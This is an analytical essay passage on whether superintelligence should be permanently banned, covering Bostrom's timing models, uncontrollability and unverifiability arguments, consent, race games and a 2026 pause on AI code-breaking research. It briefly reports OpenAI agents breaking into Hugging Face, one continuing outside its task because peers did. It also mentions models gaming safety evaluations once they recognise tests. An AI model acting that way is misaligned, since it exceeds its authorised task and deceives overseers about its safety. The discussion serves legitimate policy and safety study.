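Nick Bostrom thinks that never building superintelligence would be a great loss. He has long defined an existential catastrophe to include both extinction and the permanent destruction of part of humanity's potential, so a permanent ban might itself count as one. In 2003 he argued that, if all possible future people matter, even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He is much less patient in his recent work, because there he counts only people alive now.

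Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligent medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 years of life. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This is the threshold formula with *V* at 40 years and *G* at 1,360.

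Bostrom does not recommend a 97% gamble, since waiting may be better still. His basic model gives the best delay when research lowers the risk at a steady rate. If the risk falls from 20% to 5% in ten years, the best delay is a little over two years, when the risk is still about 15%. Waiting the full ten years would be worse than building immediately, because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and a ten-year wait is worthwhile only if the death rate is below 1.7%.

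That death rate is too high for a delay of this length. Bostrom chose a constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average, so 22% of them die in the first decade. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Only around 8% of people alive today would die during a ten-year wait, because most are young enough to survive it. If only survival counts, waiting ten years is then clearly better than building at once. The lower figure does not help the case for "never", because everyone alive today would still die eventually.

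Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about distant years, which usually lengthens the wait, and for a better quality of life afterwards, which shortens it. He also distinguishes the time before artificial general intelligence exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can examine the finished system, so he recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is good advice only if developers can keep the system contained while they study it, and many supporters of a ban think training it is already too dangerous.

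The mathematician Olle Häggström's angry reply, *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although Häggström is 58 and so has more to gain from an early launch than most people. When a reader objected on the forum LessWrong that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral problems, Bostrom answered, under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not endorse its point of view "all-things-considered". He regards the interests of existing people as one part of a fuller judgement. If future generations count too, the loss from extinction is far greater than 40 years per person, but the loss from a permanent ban might be as well. Including them strengthens the case for a long delay more than the case for "never".

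Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. He gives the example of a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Leaders might likewise keep postponing the launch of a superintelligence, particularly if a single international body controlled the date.

His basic model does recommend never building in one case, when the risk starts extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

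### If nobody can control it

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never find a controllable design for superintelligence because none exists.

Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally halts in the middle of the motorway. A car with some common sense pulls over to the hard shoulder. One that tries to work out what the passenger wants might drive to the nearest toilet. The most advanced car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has judged that exercise would be good for them. The passenger has less control as the car grows wiser, and Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both. He also considers merging people with machines, but rejects it because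 the result would no longer be human. This objection relies on an ethic of limits, and he quotes Joy in support.

Yampolskiy's example doesn't show that superintelligence should never be built. He admits that losing control need not mean extinction, and the passenger in his example ends up at the gym, annoyed but unharmed. A system that nobody can make perfectly safe is also not necessarily too dangerous to build. Yampolskiy replies that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. But a world without superintelligence isn't perfectly safe either, so people have to compare the risk of building it with the risk of not building it.

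Some mathematical results appear to support him. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies this theorem to AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. No general method can determine for every AI system whether it is safe, or whether a safe system will remain safe after rewriting its own code. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would need checking too.

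But developers need only one design that they can check, not a way to check every possible program. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, yet programmers often write programs and prove that they finish. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is just as pessimistic about open-ended use but concedes that such results describe the worst case and do not cover every restricted system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it is possible to verify one fixed system at one moment, although the calculation may take far too long. His definition of general intelligence includes open-ended self-modification, so he concludes that only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate. But a machine could surpass people at nearly everything without being allowed to alter itself. His theorem therefore supports a permanent ban on self-modifying AI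 better than it supports one on superintelligence.

A stronger version of the argument concerns time. If people could never reduce the danger from a running superintelligence below 0.1% a year, their chance of getting through a thousand years would be about 37%. Over a long enough future, almost any steady risk becomes a near-certainty. But nuclear war and engineered plagues also pose a risk every year, and a superintelligence might reduce those risks. The argument therefore supports "never" only if a superintelligence would add more danger than it removed.

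Yampolskiy's own recommendations are mild. He says people should consider "limited moratoriums" and partial bans, and he wants more money for safety research because effort does make AI safer. He also quotes people who think the problem is solvable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, regards the failure to solve it so far as only weak evidence that it is impossible. Yudkowsky once said that with 200 years to work on it, and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances, which is a reason for a very long delay but not a permanent ban.

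### If no test could show that it is safe

Superintelligence might be controllable even though nobody could ever demonstrate it. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails less than once in a hundred attempts, an engineer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run 300 such trials with superintelligence, because a single failure could kill everyone. Tests on confined systems are a poor substitute, since a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on descriptions of how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on the benchmarks, so their scores probably exaggerated how safe they were. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that tests could identify a clearly terrible system but could not reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

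Großmann also objects to waiting for proof. He quotes a 2026 call by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to stop AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved". He thinks this will never happen, because people disagree about what an AI should value, their opinions change, and AI systems help to change them. Even well-behaved systems can do damage together. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of them noted that the break-in was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Großmann concludes that safety needs constant attention. If he is right, a ban that lasts until somebody solves alignment would never end.

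Still, a risk that nobody can measure is not necessarily high. Under the formula, someone who starts with an estimate of 20% and learns nothing more would build whenever *G* is more than a quarter of *V*. Forbidding superintelligence because nobody has proved it safe also requires a rule that builders must provide the proof. Governments have such a rule for new medicines, but drug companies can test those on volunteers. Barrett and colleagues note that evidence has to become much more rigorous as the stakes rise, as it does in aviation. That standard is sensible, but it does not settle what to do when nobody can meet it. The best reason to put the burden of proof on builders is that they are risking other people's lives.

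### Whether people must consent

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out this rule because his patient decides for himself. A company that built a superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. This objection applies whatever the size of *G*, even if everybody's life expectancy would rise.

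A strict rule against imposing risks on people without their consent would forbid too much. If each person could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could build a dam or drive a lorry, since every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed allowing people to impose risks if they compensate those they harm, but nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has suggested that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept traffic partly because lorries bring their food. Building a superintelligence might meet Hansson's condition if everybody benefited and the people at risk had a say in the decision. No company can promise that today, but governments might eventually be able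 to arrange it.

People who want superintelligence can also object that they did not consent to a ban. For example, it might deprive a woman dying of cancer of the only cure. Supporters of the ban can reply that they did not give her cancer, whereas builders would be creating a new danger, and many people accept that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. This reply is less convincing if governments enforce the ban with prison sentences and air strikes, because they would then be actively preventing others from helping her.

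Her interests also differ from those of a healthy 25-year-old. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones finds that people on low incomes have more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth. Comfortable voters might therefore impose a delay on the people it would harm most. But the people now deciding whether to build superintelligence are mostly neither poor nor dying, and Binder's result suggests that they may accept more risk than humanity should.

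The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "strong public buy-in", which a large majority could give. Requiring that kind of consent supports a conditional prohibition, since the public can change its mind. It would support a permanent one only if a single refusal were enough to block development, because somebody will always refuse, and almost nobody proposes giving every individual a veto. Future generations cannot vote, and they have an interest both in existing and in inheriting whatever a safe superintelligence could provide.

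### Metzinger's moratorium

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, calls in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of conscious experience in artificial systems. It would ban all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He fears that one mistake could cause an "explosion" of suffering far larger than any in history, because people can copy software and run it at high speed. He wants to protect the machines themselves, so his argument doesn't depend on a danger to people or an ethic of human limits.

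According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Metzinger thinks that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself, and have states that feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as its own. If developers could reliably leave out any one of these, the system would not suffer and his reason for the moratorium would no longer apply. He therefore describes the moratorium as a first version, which researchers should refine as they learn more.

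*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) proposes a way to build conscious AI that does not suffer, drawing on Metzinger's account of how the self-model makes suffering possible. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) is more doubtful, because pain helps animals regulate their behaviour and it may be hard to keep that function without the suffering. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) dismisses Metzinger's argument as a category error, the mistake of treating one kind of thing as another.

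Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, also advise against deliberately building conscious AI, "at least until" people understand the benefits and dangers better. They think the worst outcome would be conscious machines that society wrongly believes to be unconscious. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. If that is still true in 2050, Metzinger's reasons for the moratorium will be as strong as they are now, and a moratorium with a set end date could last a very long time.

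Metzinger's moratorium covers different systems from a ban on superintelligence. It would forbid a machine no cleverer than a mouse if the machine might suffer, and would allow a superintelligence that felt nothing. But his worry still matters to the calculation about superintelligence, because that calculation assumes the worst outcome is worth nothing, and a future full of suffering machines would be worse than an empty one. Suppose that *G* is nine times *V*. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, rather than worth nothing, the threshold falls from 90% to 9%. Metzinger's argument also provides a reason for the Pro-Human AI Declaration's rule against designing systems that deserve personhood, which the declaration itself doesn't give.

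### Would an ethic of limits forbid a safe machine?

McKibben would object to a superintelligence that left people with nothing worth doing, even if researchers had proved it safe and it obeyed every instruction. In terms of the formula, he thinks *G* is zero or negative, so no risk is small enough to justify building it.

Bostrom considers a milder version of this idea, the "full cup": a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. He accepts that this view would justify a much longer wait, but thinks people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would have given up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but little evidence of how they would feel at age 900, when McKibben's worry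 that endless time makes every choice trivial might seem more reasonable.

The worry about effort depends on what people ask the machine to do. They could use it to design vaccines but not to conduct politics, write novels or raise children. McKibben might answer that this restraint would not last, because people who used the machine for everything would outcompete those who did not. He may well be right, but he would be predicting how people behave, so his objection to the safe machine would then be partly an estimate of risk.

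An ethic of limits is a stronger argument against particular uses of a superintelligence, such as letting it govern, than against its existence. A stricter believer in limits could say that merely sharing the world with a greater mind would diminish people, but most religious people already believe in a mind far greater than their own and do not conclude that their lives are pointless.

An ethic of limits is also hard to impose on people who reject it. The American philosopher John Rawls held that laws on fundamental questions should rest on reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Nearly everyone can accept the wish not to die as such a reason, but many thoughtful people do not share McKibben's view of what makes a life meaningful.

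Governments do sometimes legislate on such grounds. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, adopted a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings. Its preamble calls deliberately creating genetically identical people contrary to human dignity, and the prohibition would not lapse if cloning became safe. A majority can evidently turn an ethic of limits into binding law. But the protocol binds only the states that have ratified it, and a country that allowed cloning would not endanger the others. A ban on superintelligence has to hold even in countries that have never accepted the ethic behind it.

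A requirement for public consent would avoid this difficulty. If people refused a safe machine on such grounds, their opponents would have to accept the result but not agree with the reasons.

### Which calls need which ground

An estimate of risk is enough to justify the halts proposed by the biologists of 1974, the pause letter and the opponents of mirror bacteria, since each halt could end. It is also enough to justify the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The *Statement on Superintelligence* needs the argument from consent as well, because it would give the public a veto even over a system that scientists agreed was safe. Joy's main argument doesn't need an ethic of limits either, though his suggestion that some knowledge is best forgone probably does.

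The 2026 bills go further than their sponsors' arguments support. A permanent ban on grounds of danger makes sense if the risk can never fall far enough, and neither Sanders and Casar nor Sobel has made a case for that. ControlAI's draft comes closest to assuming it, since it would require courts to ignore precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. Legislators could more simply defend a ban without an expiry date by saying that they don't know what evidence would satisfy them and that a later Congress or Parliament can repeal the law. That would be an honest position, but it supports a ban until legislators decide otherwise, not a permanent one.

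McKibben's position does need an ethic of limits, and his conclusions can conflict with those of the people who fear superintelligence most. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest preparing for this by using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help to make it safe. McKibben would presumably oppose that plan even if it worked.

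## Why most of the calls were not heeded

Work stopped in the three biological cases, at least for a time or in some places, but there is no public record of an AI company giving up a model because of an open letter, a draft treaty or a bill.

| Call or case | What people would give up | Ground | Commercial value at stake | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | The weapons, but not defensive research | Risk and moral repugnance | Almost none | Very hard | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
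| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Risk | Small at the time | Hard, but few laboratories | Laboratories complied, for about seven months in most cases |
| Joy's essay, 2000 | The most dangerous GNR work | Risk and an ethic of limits | Very large | Very hard | Research continued |
| McKibben's *Enough*, 2003 | Inheritable genetic engineering, advanced robotics, nanotechnology | Ethic of limits | Very large | Varies | Many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos; the rest continued |
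| Pause letter, 2023 | Training above the level of GPT-4 for six months | Risk | Large | Moderate | Laboratories kept training |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Whole mirror organisms | Risk | Almost none | Hard, but few laboratories | Nobody seems to be building one |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence, until it is safe and the public accepts it | Risk and consent | Very large | Hard | No government has adopted the ban |
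| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Risk | Very large | Feasible for large clusters, hard for research | No government has signed |
| Data-centre bill, 2026 | New AI data centres | Risk, jobs and local costs | Very large | Easy | Congress has not passed it |
| Bills to ban superintelligence, 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently | Risk | Very large | Hard | Neither has passed |

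Biological weapons, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria were worth little to companies when work on them stopped, while halting AI would cost companies a great deal. But half the rows in the table concern AI, and much the same companies and governments ignored or rejected all five of those calls, so they are closer to one refusal than to five independent ones. The biological cases also differ from AI in several ways, not just in commercial value. It is therefore easier to use the table to argue against some explanations than to prove one right.

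### Who would collect the profits

People have sometimes turned down enormous gains, so profit, the most obvious explanation, doesn't fully explain why most of the calls were not heeded. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three cases the group investigated. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most research on it. American safety rules have made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Drug companies might have had covid vaccines more than a month earlier if they had tested them by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical objections have long kept such trials rare.

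It is unclear who could have collected these gains. No company can charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, and a month's delay would barely have changed how many doses vaccine makers sold. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies, however, can charge their customers, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 expecting it to do so.

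Profit therefore explains the outcomes better if it means money for the people who make the decision. This also explains the case of edited embryos, because clinics could charge wealthy parents for them, but governments decide whether to allow it and would not receive the fees. Medical ethics boards have even less reason to say yes, because a board takes the blame if it approves a trial that kills somebody but gets little credit for one that saves lives. No American law yet requires anybody's approval for a training run, so the company that expects the profit usually makes the decision.

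### Checking, definitions and visible danger

The difficulty of verification explains less about why these calls were not heeded than critics and supporters suggest. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspectors, while Sanders's moratorium on data centres, the easiest of these proposals to check, has made no progress. Weak verification helps explain how the Soviet Union could cheat after signing the convention. It may also discourage governments from starting talks, but no negotiation over banning superintelligence has yet got far enough to fail over inspections.

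The vagueness of the target explains the failure of Joy's call better than that of the pause letter. Joy never listed the technologies he wanted people to give up. The letter named GPT-4 as its limit, and laboratories trained stronger models anyway. Even so, AI is unusually hard to define in law. AI Impacts points out that the construction of a nuclear power station soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine.

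People sometimes act before a danger is visible. Scientists who hoped to build a mirror bacterium stopped because of an argument, before anyone had made one, but only a few specialists had to be persuaded. Where the public has to be persuaded as well, disasters seem to matter more. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts says it cannot tell whether such events turned people against a technology or gave existing opponents an example to cite. After the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban and Amodei proposed a slowdown, but nobody stopped building AI.

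False alarms have probably made some people less willing to listen. The epidemics that biologists feared from recombinant DNA in 1974 never came, gray goo did not appear, and companies have trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without humanity losing control of civilisation. However, someone who warns of a 10% risk should expect no disaster nine times out of ten. The recombinant DNA scare did not stop biologists from taking mirror bacteria seriously 50 years later.

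### Rivalry as a game

Opponents of a halt most often argue that a rival would continue the work. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the *Statement on Superintelligence* by arguing that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that he pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

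A simple game shows when this argument works. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that builds alone gets 10, and the other loses 5. If both build, each gets 2. If either or both build, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. The table gives each state's expected result.

| Choices | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
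|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | Builder 5, other −10 | Builder −10, other −25 |
| Both build | −3 each | −18 each |

At a risk of 5%, building is best whatever the other state does. A builder gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and loses 3 instead of 10 if its rival builds. Both states therefore build and end up with −3, although both would get 0 if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid this outcome, the states need an agreement that they can enforce. Better information about the danger would not help, because both governments already know that they would be better off if neither built.

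If the risk is 20%, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it would lose 10 by building alone. If it expects its rival to build, it should also build, since losing 18 is better than losing 25. The outcome therefore depends on how much the states trust each other. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 41% chance that its rival will. That threshold rises to almost 88% if the risk is 11% and falls to 15% if the risk is 50%.

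The prisoner's dilemma turns into a problem of trust when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%, because the expected loss then cancels out the prize for building alone. Below 2%, both states would rather race than hold back together. The exact thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but with any similar payoffs, governments that disagree about the risk will struggle to hold back together. If Washington put the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing would build regardless, and Washington, knowing this, would build too. The same would happen if their views were reversed.

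The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe by more than seven percentage points, a player would do better to hold back even if its rival was building.

The United States renounced biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, despite the rivalry. Being the only side without them would have put it at very little disadvantage, because it had nuclear weapons. Rivalry between countries is also a poor explanation for the failure of the pause letter. Its organisers thought six months was too short for China to catch up, and Google's closest competitor at the time was OpenAI. American companies were in much the same race with each other, and their own government could have stopped it with a law.

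### A fuller model

Roussel and colleagues studied the rivalry between two states in more detail. They adapted a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, but allowed a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. As in the one-player version, a safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe does a harm of *C*, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a state pauses, its own victory would be safe, but it becomes less likely to win.

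The other quantities are the gap between the two states' abilities, the winner's advantage *W*, and the technological uncertainty σ. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything, and a lower *W* leaves something for the loser. A higher σ means that a lead or a sprint does less to decide who wins. Write *s* for the 85% chance that a racing state's victory is safe, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If the two states are equally capable, each should pause in response to a pause when

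*C* > *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to the three combinations of *W* and σ that the paper plots.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
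| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds, they are in a Trust game like the one described above at 20%. Above the higher threshold, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing a promise from the other.

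Unequal states can also end up in what the paper calls Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose that the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, Subversion then occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. In that range, the laggard does not follow the leader's example, although at higher values of *C* it would pause as well.

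By this model, a government that considered extinction nine times as bad as victory is good should stop on its own. Most people would probably put the ratio higher. Neither the United States nor China has stopped, perhaps because their leaders think the chance of catastrophe is well below 15%, or because they care more about the next few years than the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues mention that elections can lead a government to make short-term choices that conflict with its country's long-term interest.

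Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are changing, and cite the open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But the summit did not require any company to stop, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters.

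The model has two weaknesses as an argument for relinquishment. It uses one number, *s*, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the risk falls from 15% to 5%, racing also gives less advantage, and the threshold for pausing against a racing rival drops from 8.9 to 5.2. A safer race would therefore make a one-sided pause easier to justify, which is odd. More importantly, a state that pauses in this model can still win. If both states pause, they develop a safe superintelligence more slowly, and one of them eventually wins. The results support a moratorium, but they are little evidence for or against a permanent ban, under which neither state would win.

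Neither game lets a state work on making its rival safer. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, included this option in a spreadsheet model that she describes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In one of her examples, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed but gets half the benefit of anyone else's safety research. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because making the rival's probable victory safer is worth more than a chance of beating it. Grace admits that her models have many flaws and that small changes can reverse the answer, but she argues that racing is much less obviously the right response to a racing rival than people assume.

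### Warnings from people who keep building

Paul Berg and Kate Adamala asked other scientists to hold back from work they themselves had planned to do, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned of disaster while continuing to build AI. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and report that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because others would build superintelligence without him.

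These warnings can be sincere. In the game with a 20% risk, someone who is sure that others will build does better by building too. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in this kind of collective action problem. But the public can see that the companies are building more easily than it can see their reasons, and may conclude that the danger cannot be very serious.

A company head in that position should want a halt that binds everybody, because 0 is better than −18, so support for such a halt is a way to tell the difference. Amodei and Demis Hassabis have backed a joint slowdown, but neither they nor Altman initially signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the technology safe would explain this, and it would also mean he considers the game less dangerous than he has warned.

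Hypocrisy, real or apparent, can't be the main reason the calls failed, because governments also ignored Joy, who was not building the technologies he warned about.

### Does everything possible get built?

If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, the calls may have been bound to fail in the long run. Grace counters this fatalism by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed down or avoided for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include fracking, human cloning and vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators stopped human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

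She adds that economic forces are weaker than people think even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans every year.

The conjecture allows for such delays, because doctors did get penicillin and the strep A trials did resume. But a claim about what eventually happens can't explain why a call failed within three years, or show that a ban would fail this century. Grace complains that people who think a halt can't last for ever tend to treat it as worthless. A 30-year delay would matter a great deal to people alive today.

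Grace also argues that a machine likely to kill its maker is worthless to that maker, so nobody has an economic incentive to build it. This holds if builders know the danger, but most of them think they will probably survive and become rich. Grace accepts that people who are mistaken about the danger may build one anyway.

Matthijs Maas has looked for a wider range of cases and made a preliminary list of about 160 candidates, many of which need more research. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas suggests that states have been helped to hold back on their own when the route to a technology was long, its payoff was uncertain, and it offered nothing profitable on the way. Often, a single institution also controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI mostly lacks these features. Several companies compete, and they can sell each model while they train the next one. The public is worried about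 AI but also uses it.

The most important difference may be the profits companies earn while developing the technology. According to AI Impacts, nuclear plants became steadily cheaper as engineers built more of them, until regulation and protest slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers did not find ways to make them cheaper, and nuclear power struggled to compete. Under the main calls for restraint in AI, companies could mostly keep selling their existing models, so they would keep earning income and gaining experience.

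Restraint that depends on a taboo among scientists can also end suddenly. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Even restraint as successful as the resistance to nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, stopping half the projects might achieve very little.

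### Restraint that nobody remembers

Calls for restraint may seem to fail more often than they do, because abandoned projects leave few records. Suppose that 30 of 100 calls succeed. If historians know of one in ten of the successes and half of the failures, they will count 3 successes and 35 failures, a success rate of about 8% rather than 30%.

Selection can also bias the table toward success, since the biological cases are included only because work stopped. Nobody has a complete list of calls from which to calculate the true success rate.

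It is also too early to say that the calls about AI have failed for good. The pause letter asked laboratories to pause immediately, and they did not. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* is little more than a year old, and Nixon renounced biological weapons after the United States had been developing them for about 25 years.

### The request to stop breaking codes

A recent case shows that restraint can go unnoticed while it is happening. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the US government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, which protects bank accounts and private messages. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. *The NSA's secret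 scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal the results.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal's summary of the report (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that announced no pause. The companies said that they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will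 not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that testing codes makes them stronger.

On 6 December, however, Reuters reported that all three companies had paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays its account that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to the Scripps News journalist Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies have certainly restricted their findings and have probably stopped much of the research.

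If so, AI companies heeded a call for restraint within months, despite competing with each other and with China. The request fits the pattern of the biological cases. Breaking encryption would bring an AI company little income, the forbidden work was fairly narrow, and only a few laboratories could do it. The companies had found the danger themselves. The delay also gives them and everyone else time to move to newer codes without the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

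Rivalry with China gave the government a reason to stop the research, because a discovery that a spy could copy might help China more than the United States. Being first was therefore not clearly an advantage. The same argument could apply to superintelligence if companies cannot protect their models from theft, but governments have not drawn that conclusion.

Critics replied that Chinese developers would find the weaknesses anyway. One critic quoted in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) expected this within six to nine months, while Mowshowitz guessed about a year. A pause also keeps defenders from learning which codes will fail. Because the companies are still improving their general models, code-breaking will keep getting easier for anyone who resumes it. Mowshowitz sees the same difficulties in slowing AI as a whole, but would accept them here if the consequences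 of a broken code were bad enough. Nate Soares, whose organisation wrote the draft treaty, remarked that "it turns out that we can regulate math."

According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Code-breaking would continue under government control, which is closer to non-proliferation than to relinquishment.
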